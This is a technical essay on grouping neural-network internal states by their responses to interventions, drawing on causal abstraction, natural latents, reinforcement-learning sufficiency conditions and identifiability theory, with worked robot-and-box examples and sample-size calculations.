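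To test whether a network works this way, researchers assign a group of neurons to each of the two intermediate results and carry out interchange interventions. Like Huang and Chang's transplants, these run the network on a base input but give a chosen group of neurons the activations they had on a source input. Suppose the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, and the source input is a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles. Only one pair matches in each input, so the answer to both is False. The researchers rerun the base input with the first-pair neurons set to their values from the source. In the algorithm, the same swap makes both pairs mismatched and changes the answer to True, so the network should also answer True. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree.

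Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that agrees with the algorithm in every trial. They report that one can find a rotation of the activations that makes the algorithm fit a network trained on the task, whose method is not apparent from its weights. The search must be limited, since an arbitrarily flexible map would make almost any algorithm fit.

Causal abstraction requires someone to propose an algorithm, whereas the interventional classes require only a list of interventions and outcomes. The two can differ even when the algorithm is right. Suppose a researcher takes internal states from the layer that holds both intermediate results and lets the network finish. The network answers True if both pairs match or neither does, so those states form one class, and all other states form a second. The algorithm, however, distinguishes four combinations of results. Adding interchange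 interventions separates all four. For example, setting the first result to "mismatched" changes the answer to False if both pairs matched, but leaves it True if neither did. Each combination then has its own class, but the partition does not identify the classes as combinations of two yes-or-no variables.

#### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, are interested in hidden variables that different minds would share. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything two observations have in common and that one can work out from either observation alone. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the observations and $\Lambda$ is the latent, the two conditions are

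$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. They call the first condition mediation and the second redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in a distant one.

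These conditions concern the distribution of observations and involve no interventions. Suppose two cameras film the robot's box, boxes differ visibly only in colour, and each image has its own random specks. The colour is then a natural latent of the two images, but it doesn't affect the classes of a robot that can only push. Magnetism can't be a natural latent of the images because it doesn't show in either of them, yet it splits the classes once the robot has a magnet.

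### Whole situations instead of properties

Philosophers have offered a reason to group states by their effects. Geiger and colleagues repeat Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and is shown a crimson target. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. The better explanation is that the target was red, and grouping shades by whether the bird pecks at them gives exactly the category red.

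Most theories of concepts include more conditions than this definition does. In 1998, the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed five: concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they combine into thoughts and more complex concepts, many of them are learned, and different people can share them. Interventional classes do not easily meet the third condition. For example, one of the robot's eight classes is "red, light, magnetic box", but none is simply "red", which is the part someone could reuse in thinking about a red door.

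One reply is to use fewer interventions or coarser outcomes, as when looking alone gave colour and pushing alone gave weight, but the result then depends on which subset someone chooses. There are $(2^8 - 2)/2 = 127$ ways to divide the eight classes into two groups, and colour, weight and magnetism are only three of them. If the robot's only instrument were a gate that opened for boxes that were red or heavy but not both, the gate would divide the boxes in another of these ways, one with no ordinary name. If a researcher tries many subsets and keeps only those that give familiar properties, the results will be familiar because of that selection. It is safer to fix the subsets in advance, for instance by taking each of the robot's actions separately.

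To examine whether a network itself builds wholes from reusable parts, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several of Fodor's conditions into tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They tested five image networks on 18 kinds of picture and gave each kind a nonsense name. Each kind combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of clean-edged ovals. With a simple classifier on top, the networks named about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly. Probes trained on a layout, shape or edge in only one combination recognised it in new combinations about 75 per cent of the time. When Lovering and Pavlick deleted the main direction that carried layout, probes could no longer read the layout but could mostly still read the shape and edge.

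All five networks failed the last test, which checked whether the parts affect the naming. After the same deletion, the names the system produced still matched the right layout far more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may hold "horizontal" and "oval" separately but also hold "horizontal oval" as a unit, and use only the unit for naming. If so, classes that describe whole situations would more accurately describe how it names pictures. But the deletion may also have left some layout information behind, since it removed only one direction, and deleting more directions damaged every property at once.

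### Classes that depend on the tests

When the robot got a magnet, the number of classes rose from four to eight, although nothing in its network had changed. That seems odd if the classes are supposed to be what the network has learned. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a related objection to Harding's (2023) proposal, which attributes a representation to a system only relative to a task. It argues that this makes the attributions less general and so weaker as explanations. For example, if a network represents weight only "for lifting", that doesn't explain why it is also good at stacking.

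However, new interventions can split classes but never merge them, so later tests can overturn a finding that two states are the same but not a finding that they differ. Two teams that tested the same states with different interventions can also combine their results by putting two states in the same class exactly when both teams did. To explain success at both lifting and stacking, a researcher can include both tasks in the set.

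Human categories also seem to depend on what people need them for. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses research on colour words by Zaslavsky and colleagues. Languages divide the same chart of colours into different numbers of categories, in ways that closely match the predictions of a mathematical trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. On this account, how finely a language divides the chart depends on what its speakers need to communicate. Few people would conclude that speakers of a language with fewer colour words have no colour concepts. The analogy supports only part of the reply, though, because a community's needs are facts about its speakers, whereas a researcher may choose interventions that have nothing to do with the network's purpose.

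### Room for error

People can have a concept and misapply it. Lovering and Pavlick note that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. If states are classed by their true effects, this kind of mistake is impossible. Suppose that a few heavy boxes look exactly like light ones, so that the network is in the same state for both. The state's true response to a push is then an average over the two kinds of box, as it was when the network no longer represented the weight. That average determines the state's class, so the state is in the right class by definition, even when the box in front of the robot is one of the rare heavy ones.

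The same difficulty arises for theories that define representation in terms of information, as when smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, carrying information is factive, so a state can't carry the information that a box is light unless the box is light. A theory that equated representing with carrying information in this sense would therefore rule out misrepresentation.

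Errors become possible if the classes depend on what the network predicts. Let $Q(y \mid do(i), h)$ be the probability that the network assigns to outcome $y$ when it is in state $h$ and somebody performs intervention $i$. Two states belong to the same class if they have the same $Q$ for every intervention and outcome. Suppose the network predicts that light boxes will move with probability 0.9, but someone spills glue on the floor and the true probability falls to 0.3. The network's prediction stays at 0.9 until it learns about the glue, and its error is the gap between $Q$ and the true probability $P$.

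This reply requires a network that makes forecasts, and many networks don't. Training a separate model on the true outcomes won't show what the network expects, because with enough data that model learns the 0.3 regardless. For a robot that only issues commands, the commands may be a substitute. If the robot grips a heavy box loosely and drops it, the loose grip is evidence that the network took the box to be light.

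Philosophers disagree about whether a test for representation must allow for error. Harding's criteria require it, on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* rejects the requirement, arguing that neither explains anything by itself. This matters to an overseer because a system that acts on a false forecast can be dangerous even if its internal states carry accurate information.

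### Different concepts with the same effects

Philosophers traditionally distinguish a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. Räz takes a concept's meaning in a network to include some inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Two concepts with different meanings may have the same effects. For example, a box may stay put because it is heavy or because it is stuck to the floor. If both kinds of box move with probability 0.2 when pushed, a robot that can only push will put them in the same class.

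Merging the two concepts does not affect predictions about pushes, and the definition would separate them if the experiment included a solvent. With a language model, the researcher can also test inferences. Asking "Would the box move if someone dissolved the glue?" is an intervention and the answer is an outcome, so states that support different inferences fall into different classes. The definition still merges concepts that agree in every answer and every event. Someone who thinks such concepts are distinct must reject the definition, but it is hard to see what evidence could show which of them a network had.

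A different kind of merger occurs when two properties always go together in the available examples. If every red box is heavy and every blue one weighs little, there are only two classes, and more tests on those boxes can't show whether a class is based on colour or weight. The researcher has to build a red box that weighs little. Räz describes a similar problem with images, where a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. He treats it as a version of the indeterminacy of reference, W. V. O. Quine's thesis that the evidence doesn't settle which things a word refers to.

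### Matching human concepts

A method that chooses from a list of human concepts always returns a human concept. Räz regards this as a weakness, because the best match may be wrong if the right concept isn't on the list. Interventional classes can be identified without a list, but people may not recognise them.

In their work on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. In each agent's model, the hidden variables account for all the dependence between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under these strict conditions, Alice can be certain her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variables he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

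The two-camera example shows why. Suppose that Alice's variable is the box's colour. If Bob's variables did not determine the colour, both images would still show the same colour, so they would not be independent given his variables. Bob's variables must therefore determine the colour. For the other direction, Bob can use either whole image as his hidden variable, because the two images are independent given either one. Alice's variable must then be a function of each image separately, which is the redundancy condition. If it included the specks in the first image, Bob could use the second image, and Alice's variable would not be a function of his.

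If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can translate the other's latents into their own. If the latents slightly violate the mediation and redundancy conditions, Bob's still leave only a little uncertainty about Alice's. But the theorem requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions, which is a strong assumption when one is a person and the other is a network that is much better than people at the same task.

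Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Cheryl's potassium deficiency explains the whole connection between her bananas and her migraines, but she also eats bananas on some days when she isn't deficient, so eating one doesn't show that she is. No variable meets both conditions exactly in her case.

The earlier proof that the interventional partition is the coarsest sufficient one gives a similar guarantee without the redundancy condition. It implies that if a person's description of a state predicts every response in the set, the description also determines the state's class, though the class needn't determine the description. Under either guarantee, the translation can still be long. "Heavy" covers four of the robot's eight classes, and in a large network a familiar word could correspond to thousands.

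Someone also has to name the classes. Räz stresses that it takes human interpretation to say that a network has learned the concept "airplane", even when it has learned something that helps it recognise hangars. However, the name can be tested. If a researcher calls a class "airplane", a picture of a chrome pipe with bars across it should put the network in a state outside that class. To check this, the researcher can show the network the pipe in one run and a plane in another, give it the same later inputs in both, and compare the outputs.

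## When the classes keep everything that matters

By definition, an interventional class determines the response to every intervention in the set. An overseer may also want to use the classes to choose actions, or to follow them from one moment to the next. A grouping is sufficient for a given purpose if knowing a state's class is as good as knowing the state itself for that purpose, so it can be sufficient for one purpose but not for another.

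### Predicting, choosing and updating

The most developed account of these purposes comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compare the conditions that methods in this field place on an agent's summary of its history. The same conditions apply to groupings of internal states. Let $\phi(h)$ be the label that a grouping gives to the internal state $h$. The label is sufficient for predicting outcomes if

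$$P(o \mid do(a), h) = P(o \mid do(a), \phi(h)) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and next observation } o.$$

For choosing actions, let $Q^*(h, a)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The label is sufficient for choosing if states that share a label also share these values:

$$\phi(h) = \phi(h') \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(h, a) = Q^*(h', a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

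Finally, let $h^+$ be the internal state after the next action and observation. The label is sufficient for updating if the old label, the action and the observation determine the new label, so that for some function $\psi$

$$\phi(h^+) = \psi(\phi(h), a, o).$$

Suppose the robot has time for one action and earns a point if the box moves. Colour doesn't affect what any action earns, so two classes, light and heavy, are sufficient for choosing an action, but they don't predict the colour the robot will see if it looks. Now suppose the robot can look and push, and will later earn a point for putting a magnetic box on the left or a non-magnetic one on the right. The four classes from the earlier example predict colour and movement exactly but don't help the robot sort the boxes. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states the general result that sufficiency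 for prediction doesn't imply sufficiency for control. Here, the researcher can make the classes sufficient for sorting by adding the sorting actions to the intervention set and recording the reward as an outcome.

The condition for choosing compares the value of each action because the value of the situation as a whole isn't enough. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves that a label can predict values perfectly and still fail to predict the right action. For example, a robot may get the same value from fetching a box three steps to its left as from fetching one three steps to its right, but it has to set off in a different direction. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) shows that grouping states by their best action alone can be enough when each state has only one best action.

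A label can be sufficient for choosing an action but not for updating the label afterwards. For example, suppose two machines each have one button and drop coins into a sealed tray. One pays a single coin on the first press, and the other pays a single coin on the second. Both will pay one coin in total, so they have the same value and can share a label. After one press, only the second machine still has a coin to pay, so they need different labels, but the old label doesn't determine which machine is which.

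If every state gets the same label, the next label is certain, so updating is trivial. Ni and colleagues point out that this useless label satisfies the updating condition, so researchers have to combine that condition with others.

Predicting the next observation isn't enough for updating either. *Architecture Before the Formula* (Rosario Freytes, 2026) gives a deterministic example with six states, in which a lamp is on only in state $A$. State $x$ leads to $u$ and then to $A$, state $y$ leads to $v$ and then to $B$, and the system stays in $A$ or $B$ after reaching it. Suppose states are grouped by whether the lamp is on now and whether it will be on after one step. Then $x$ and $y$ are in the same class, because the lamp is off at both times. But $u$ and $v$ are in different classes, because the lamp comes on one step after $u$ and not after $v$. The class that contains $x$ and $y therefore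 doesn't determine the next class.

Combining the conditions removes these failures. Ni and colleagues prove that a label is sufficient for choosing if it predicts observations and expected rewards and can be updated, and *Informed POMDP* (2023) uses a closely related result. Such a label is sufficient because one can plan with the labels alone, working out the value of each label at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the present. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) calls a summary that supports this kind of planning an information state. It must predict rewards and what the summary itself will be at the next step, but it needn't predict every observation. For example, weight alone would be enough in the task of moving the box.

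Ni and colleagues also prove that a label determines the expected reward if it determines the action values and predicts the next label. This is because the expected reward for an action is the action's value minus the expected value of the next position, with any discount applied. The two coin machines show why the second condition is necessary, since they have the same value but pay at different times.

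### Why longer tests are needed

A grouping is closed if it satisfies the updating condition. Classes based on single actions often aren't closed. Suppose that in one internal state the network has registered a box of medium weight, which moves with probability 0.55 at every push. In another, it has registered nothing about the weight, and the box is equally likely to be light or heavy. A single push moves the box with probability 0.55 from either state. Two pushes in a row both move it with probability $0.55^2 \approx 0.30$ from the first state, but with probability $0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.425$ from the second.

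The two states also diverge after one successful push. The medium box still has a 0.55 chance of moving again, but the box of unknown weight now has a chance of $0.425 / 0.55$, or about 0.77, because a box that has just moved is probably light.

The same division shows why histories that agree on all future action sequences will continue to agree. Let $x$ be a history, and suppose that the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$. For any later actions $\mathbf{a}'$ and observations $\mathbf{o}'$,

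$$P(\mathbf{o}' \mid x, a, o, do(\mathbf{a}')) = \frac{P(o, \mathbf{o}' \mid x, do(a, \mathbf{a}'))}{P(o \mid x, do(a))}.$$

Both probabilities on the right are for tests that the agent could have begun at $x$. If another history gives the same probability for every such test, each side of the equation has the same value for both histories. The updating part of Churilov's theorem uses this step. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) describes how a model of the kind Littman and colleagues proposed uses the same step to update its list of predictions after each action and observation.

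The argument needs tests of every length. Wang (2026) points out in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* that if tests have a fixed maximum length, the length on which two states are guaranteed to agree drops by one with every step. Two states that agree on all tests of up to ten steps are guaranteed to agree only on tests of up to nine steps after the next action, and up to eight after the one following it.

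Wang studies models that are still in training, where the interventions are further training steps. Two copies of a model that behave identically can still learn differently later, because the training program stores information from earlier steps. Adam, a widely used training rule, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradients (the signals that determine which way the weight moves) and a running average $v$ of their squares. It moves the weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. A long run of gradients equal to 1 gives $m = 1$ and $v = 1$, and a long run equal to 2 gives $m = 2$ and $v = 4$, so the ratio is 1 in both cases. If the next gradient is 1 for both, the usual settings give ratios of 1.00 and 0.95, and the copies begin to diverge. Wang's experiments on two language models had mixed results. In one, Mistral-7B, whether later training revealed such differences depended on the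 training context.

### Histories and hidden states

The proof of closure applies to histories, and closure can fail for the hidden states of a system. Rosario Freytes shows this with a chain of seven states and no actions. An observer sees 1 in state $B$ and 0 in every other state.

- $a$ always leads to $c$, and $c$ leads to $A$ or $B$ with equal probability.
- $b$ leads to $d$ or $e$ with equal probability, $d$ always leads to $A$, and $e$ always leads to $B$.
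- $A$ and $B$ lead back to themselves.

From both $a$ and $b$, the observer sees two 0s and then either 0 forever or 1 forever, each with probability 0.5, so the observer can never tell the two states apart. But the random choice between these outcomes happens on the second step from $a$ and on the first step from $b$.

If states are grouped by their future observations, $a$ and $b$ are in the same class, but $c$, $d$ and $e$ are in three different ones, because future observations are still uncertain from $c$ and already determined from $d$ and $e$. The system always moves from $a$ to the class of $c$, but never moves there from $b$. The class that $a$ and $b$ share therefore doesn't determine the probabilities of the next class.

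A grouping without this defect is called lumpable. In a lumpable grouping, any two states $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same class have the same probability of moving into each class $C$. With actions, the condition is

$$\sum_{x' \in C} P(x' \mid x_1, do(a)) = \sum_{x' \in C} P(x' \mid x_2, do(a)) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and class } C.$$

If the two states must also yield the same rewards, *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the condition model irrelevance, or bisimulation.

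Repeated splitting finds the coarsest lumpable grouping of a finite chain. The procedure starts by grouping states that look the same now, then splits any class whose members have different probabilities of entering some class, and repeats the splitting until nothing changes. Here the starting classes are $B$ and everything else. The first round separates $c$ and $e$ from the rest because they can move directly to $B$. The second separates $a$ from $b$ because $a$ leads to $c$ and $b$ doesn't. The procedure then stops with six classes, one more than grouping by future observations gives.

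Someone who sees only the 0s and 1s never faces the problem. One step after $b$, they can't tell whether the system is in $d$ or $e$, so they still give even odds, just as they do one step after $a$. But a researcher who reads a network's internal states can see which state the system is in.

A similar case could arise if a language model picks each word partly at random and we record only its final yes or no. An early word might settle the answer from one internal state, while the answer stays open until the last word from another. If "yes" is equally likely from both states, they are in the same class, even though the states that follow them are in different classes. Recording every word would separate the two, because the early word would predict the answer in only one case.

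### What it costs to merge two states

Trained networks are unlikely to meet any of these conditions exactly, so it is useful to know how much is lost in a merger. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, ask when learning to predict a system amounts to learning its state. ("Ontic" refers to how a system is, rather than how someone describes it.) They fix a set of questions that one could put to the system, called queries, and define a state as a function $f$ that gives a numerical answer $f(q)$ to every query $q$. This is a response signature with one number per intervention, such as the probability that the box moves. The distance between two states is the largest difference between their answers to any one query.

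In this setup, an encoder compresses the answers to some queries into a learned state. A predictor then uses this state to estimate the answers to other queries, the targets. The encoder corresponds to the subject network, and the learned state corresponds to the network's internal state.

If the encoder gives two states $f$ and $g$ the same learned state, the predictor has to give the same answers for both. Let $L^*$ be the smallest worst-case error that any predictor can achieve with a given encoder. Zhang and colleagues prove that

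$$L^* = \tfrac{1}{2} \max |f(p) - g(p)|,$$

where the maximum (strictly, a supremum) covers all targets $p$ and all pairs of states that the encoder merges. If a network merges light and heavy boxes and the target is a push, the two right answers are 0.9 and 0.2. The best single answer is halfway between them, at 0.55, and its error is $(0.9 - 0.2)/2 = 0.35$. Any other answer is further from one of the two.

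#### From prediction to recovery

A learned state can give accurate answers to the targets without preserving the whole list. If pushing is the only target, an encoder that merges red and blue boxes can still predict perfectly. Zhang and colleagues measure this gap with query ambiguity. For a set of targets $P$ and a tolerance $r$, the ambiguity $\omega_P(r)$ is the largest distance between two states whose answers to every target in $P$ differ by at most $r$.

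Let $R^*$ be the smallest worst-case error with which anyone could reconstruct the complete state from the learned state. Their main theorem is

$$L^* \le R^* \le \omega_P(2L^*).$$

The lower bound holds because reconstructing all the answers to within some error also gives the targets to within the same error. For the upper bound, the lemma implies that merged states differ by at most $2L^*$ on the targets, and the ambiguity limits how far apart such states can be overall.

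If pushing is the only target and colours are merged, $L^* = 0$ but the ambiguity is 1, because looking gives opposite results for a red box and a blue one. If looking, pushing and the magnet are all targets, any two kinds of box differ by at least 0.7 on one of them. A worst-case prediction error below 0.35 then guarantees that the learned state distinguishes all eight kinds.

The guarantee depends on the worst-case error, whereas training usually minimises the average error. Suppose one box in a hundred is heavy and a predictor always answers 0.9. Its average error is only 0.007, but its error on a heavy box is 0.7. A predictor can therefore have a low average error and still merge heavy boxes with the rest. The theorem also assumes that the targets separate the states. If they don't, even perfect prediction may leave a large ambiguity. Finally, the theorem concerns the best possible reconstruction,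 which may be hard to find.

#### How many targets are enough

With many possible states, a researcher can't test every query. Zhang and colleagues show that fewer are enough if the states vary in only a few ways. They assume that, for any distance $\varepsilon$ up to 1, at most $C\varepsilon^{-d}$ representative states are needed to have one within $\varepsilon$ of every state. The exponent $d$ acts as a dimension. They also assume that the queries not used as inputs reveal at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance between any two states. Then, for any sufficiently large budget $m$, there is a set of at most $m$ targets such that every encoder satisfies

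$$R^* \le \frac{2}{\alpha} L^* + \frac{2 + \alpha}{\alpha} \left( \frac{C^2}{2m} \right)^{1/(2d)}.$$

The last term comes from counting pairs. One query per pair is enough to tell $N$ representatives apart, or about $N^2/2$ queries in total. A budget of $m$ queries therefore covers about $\sqrt{2m}$ representatives, with gaps about $(C/\sqrt{2m})^{1/d}$ wide between them. Halving this term takes $2^{2d}$ times as many queries, which is 4 times as many in one dimension, 64 in three, and over a million in ten.

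This rate can't be improved in general if the same targets must work for every encoder. For each $d$ above 1, Zhang and colleagues construct a family of states in which any set of $m$ targets omits the query that best separates some pair. Some encoder merges exactly that pair. But if one chooses the target after seeing the encoder, a single query is enough for the same family. By analogy, a set of tests meant for all networks may have to be far larger than one designed for a particular network, although designing the smaller set requires knowing which states the network merges.

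In practice, a researcher knows the prediction error only on recorded examples. Zhang and colleagues account for this by adding two terms to the bound: the largest distance from any possible example to the nearest recorded one, and the most that the predictions can change over that distance. Recording more examples reduces these terms but can't make up for missing targets.

#### Tests on artificial systems and rat neurons

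Zhang and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial systems in which they could calculate every answer. A state was a point on a sphere, a combination of independent angles (a torus), or a list of 16,384 independent numbers. Each query passed one coordinate of the state through an S-shaped function and had 32,768 possible targets. The researchers trained encoders and predictors on 4,096 states and tested them on 256 others. To recover a state, they looked for the one whose answers best matched the predictions.

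The number of targets needed depended heavily on the type of system. They calculated that 211 randomly chosen targets give at least a 95 per cent chance of separating all states on a 32-dimensional sphere, and 452 do so for 32 angles. For the independent numbers, it takes 32,711 of the 32,768 targets.

When the targets separated the states, every measured recovery error was below the theoretical limit, typically about 7.5 per cent of it. The theorem means that errors should stay below the limit, so the size of the gap is more informative. Zhang and colleagues also calculated limits for all possible states, subject to assumptions about rounding error. These averaged 0.06 for the angles, 0.23 for the independent numbers and 0.90 for the sphere, where the largest possible distance between two states was 1.81. The guarantee for the sphere is therefore weak, mainly because its worst-case prediction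 error was about 0.10, compared with less than 0.01 for the others.

They then used recordings of neurons in and near the hippocampus of four rats, from 25 sessions. Each query asked how often a given neuron had fired in the last second. To check whether the activity varied in relatively few ways, they counted how many representative moments were needed to come close to all the others. The count was a median of 15 per cent lower than when they time-shifted each neuron's record to break its alignment with the rest. But the representatives typically made up almost a third of all the moments, so the activity still varied in many ways. Predictions of held-out neurons beat a constant guess by 21 per cent with all the targets and by 7 per cent with half of them.

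Nobody knows the true state of a rat's brain, so Zhang and colleagues used the internal state of a larger trained model as a substitute. They trained a smaller model separately on the same task and tried to reconstruct the larger model's state from the smaller one's. They could reconstruct only 2.4 percentage points more of the variance from the small model after training than before. The average gain was positive for all four rats, but for three of them it was smaller than its standard deviation across repeated runs. This is weak evidence that learning to predict recovers a state, and the state tested was that of another model.

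The rat experiment also involved no interventions on the neurons. The theorem applies equally if each query is an intervention, but measuring the answers then requires intervening.

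## When data can determine the classes

Every internal state has a response signature, measured or not, so the definition always divides the states into classes. But a researcher has only a record of some states, some interventions and the outcomes. The classes are identifiable if an unlimited record of the same kind would determine them uniquely, which requires the record to determine the response signatures. Recovering the classes from a limited record also requires the signatures of different classes to differ by more than the errors in estimating them. The data then determine which states belong to the same class, but do not give the classes names or coordinates.

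### From a log to response signatures

Suppose a researcher has a log of the robot's internal states, actions and outcomes. For any state $h$, the fraction of pushes after which the box moved estimates $P(y \mid a, h)$, but the response signature consists of the probabilities $P(y \mid do(a), h)$. The two are equal if there is no confounding, meaning that among cases with the same $h$, nothing outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome. This assumption holds if the robot chose its actions from $h$ alone, possibly using a random number generator. It may fail if a human operator who could see the box decided when to push.

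The same assumption covers sequences of actions. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Space as an Interventional Invariant*, group an agent's histories by what would follow under each way of acting, and they set out when a log is enough to find the groups. For two actions, the rule is

$$P(o_1, o_2 \mid h, do(a_1, a_2)) = P(o_1 \mid h, a_1)\,P(o_2 \mid h, a_1, o_1, a_2).$$

For the box of unknown weight, multiplying 0.55 by 0.77 gives the earlier figure of about 0.425 for two successful pushes, even if nobody planned two pushes in advance. The choice of the second action can depend on anything in the log so far, but not on anything hidden that also affects the outcome.

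The log must also have coverage, meaning that every action has at least a fixed minimum probability of being tried from every state. Yang and colleagues show that if some actions are never tried, the log still determines the classes for the remaining actions, but these classes are coarser. If a robot never held out its magnet, its log would determine four classes of box instead of eight.

Finally, the system has to be stable. If a robot's arm wears out, so that a push moves light boxes with probability 0.9 in the first week and 0.7 in the last, the log may give an average of 0.8, which describes neither week. Similarly, while a network is still training, changes to its later layers can alter the effects of an internal state even when the activations in that state are unchanged.

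A researcher can design experiments on the network's own outputs to meet all three conditions. The researcher freezes the weights, saves an internal state, intervenes, records the output, and restores the state before trying the next intervention. If the rest of the computation involves no randomness, one trial per intervention gives the exact response. A language model also computes a probability for every possible next word, so the researcher can read these probabilities directly instead of estimating them by sampling. Effects on the outside world are harder to test this way because, except in a simulation, the researcher can't restore the world to its exact earlier state, for example after a box has been pushed.

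### How many trials it takes

When outcomes are random, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in an observed frequency. If an outcome has true probability $p$ and occurs in a fraction $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent trials, then

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable risk $\alpha$ gives $n = \ln(2/\alpha)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. For an error below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, this is $\ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8$, so a researcher needs 738 trials for each pair of state and action. This number is conservative because the inequality holds for every $p$. The normal approximation gives about 385 trials when $p$ is 0.5, and fewer when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If the robot pushes only once in every hundred visits to a state, it needs about 73,800 visits to collect 738 pushes.

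The more the classes differ, the larger the error a researcher can tolerate. Suppose any two classes differ by at least $\delta$ in the probability of some outcome, and every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Estimates for two states in the same class then differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, while estimates for states in different classes differ by at least $\delta - 2\varepsilon$ for some outcome. A researcher can tell these cases apart if $\delta > 4\varepsilon$. An error of 0.05 is therefore small enough if the classes differ by more than 0.2. The smallest such difference between two kinds of box is 0.7, so any error below 0.175 is small enough for the boxes.

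The 95 per cent confidence applies to a single probability, so across many pairs some estimates will probably be off by more than the margin of error. Dividing the risk $\alpha$ by the number of pairs keeps the chance of any such error below 5 per cent. The table gives the results for one pair, for the eight kinds of box with three actions, and for the 800 internal states of a network that also registers brightness.

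| Largest error | State–action pairs | Trials per pair | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 1,374 | 32,976 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 2,295 | 5,508,000 |
| 0.175 | 1 | 61 | 61 |
| 0.175 | 24 | 113 | 2,712 |
| 0.175 | 2,400 | 188 | 451,200 |

The number of trials per pair grows slowly, but the total grows with the number of states. Pooling all 100 brightness levels would eliminate most of the trials, but the researcher doesn't know beforehand that brightness is irrelevant. In a large network, an internal state is a vector of thousands of numbers that may never recur exactly, so researchers have to assume that similar states respond in similar ways. Allowing longer tests also increases the number of trials, since the robot's three actions form 88,572 sequences of up to ten steps.

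Small differences also take many trials to detect. Telling a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.51 requires an error below 0.0025, or about 295,000 trials per pair. No finite number of trials can establish exact equality, so a researcher who reports that two states belong to the same class is assuming that any difference between them would be larger than some minimum. Identifiability itself doesn't require this assumption, because with unlimited data the error shrinks to zero and any fixed difference eventually shows.

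### A partition without coordinates

Once the signatures are known, only the names of the classes are arbitrary. Two researchers could number the eight classes of box in any of 40,320 orders, but they would agree on which states belong together and on each class's signature, for example that its boxes move with probability 0.9 when pushed. They wouldn't get the word "light" from the signatures, or a weight axis running from light to heavy.

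Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state this kind of freedom openly. They ask researchers to name three things for every claim: the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the interventions the claim relies on, and the equivalence class (the set of hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart using the available evidence). Here the estimand is the partition of internal states by their responses to a stated list of interventions, and the equivalence class consists of the different ways of naming the same groups.

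One method with a stated guarantee is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts. Under its assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't recover either one separately, so the guarantee doesn't justify calling the result "the sentiment feature".

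Most identifiability theory has this more ambitious aim of recovering the variables behind the data, such as weight and brightness. Passive data are often not enough to do this. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and both follow the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Then $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and follow the same distribution. A researcher who sees only an unknown mixture of the variables therefore cannot use these distributions to choose between the two pairs.

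*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with a network feature that has two values, $u$ and $v$, each occurring half the time. One explanation is that two concepts are equally common, and one always produces $u$ while the other always produces $v$. Another is that a concept $a$, present in three-quarters of cases, produces $u$ two-thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise, while a concept $b$, present in the remaining quarter, always produces $v$. Both explanations match the observed frequencies exactly, but seeing $v$ identifies the concept only under the first. Under the second, $a$ and $b$ are equally likely when $v$ occurs.

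Their main theorem describes the ambiguity that remains after a researcher adds assumptions about how concepts are distributed and how they produce features. A transformation of the concepts remains possible only if it is compatible with both kinds of assumption. In dictionary learning, the problem that sparse autoencoders approximate, each concept has a direction and at most $s$ concepts are active at once. If every set of $2s$ directions is linearly independent, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale.

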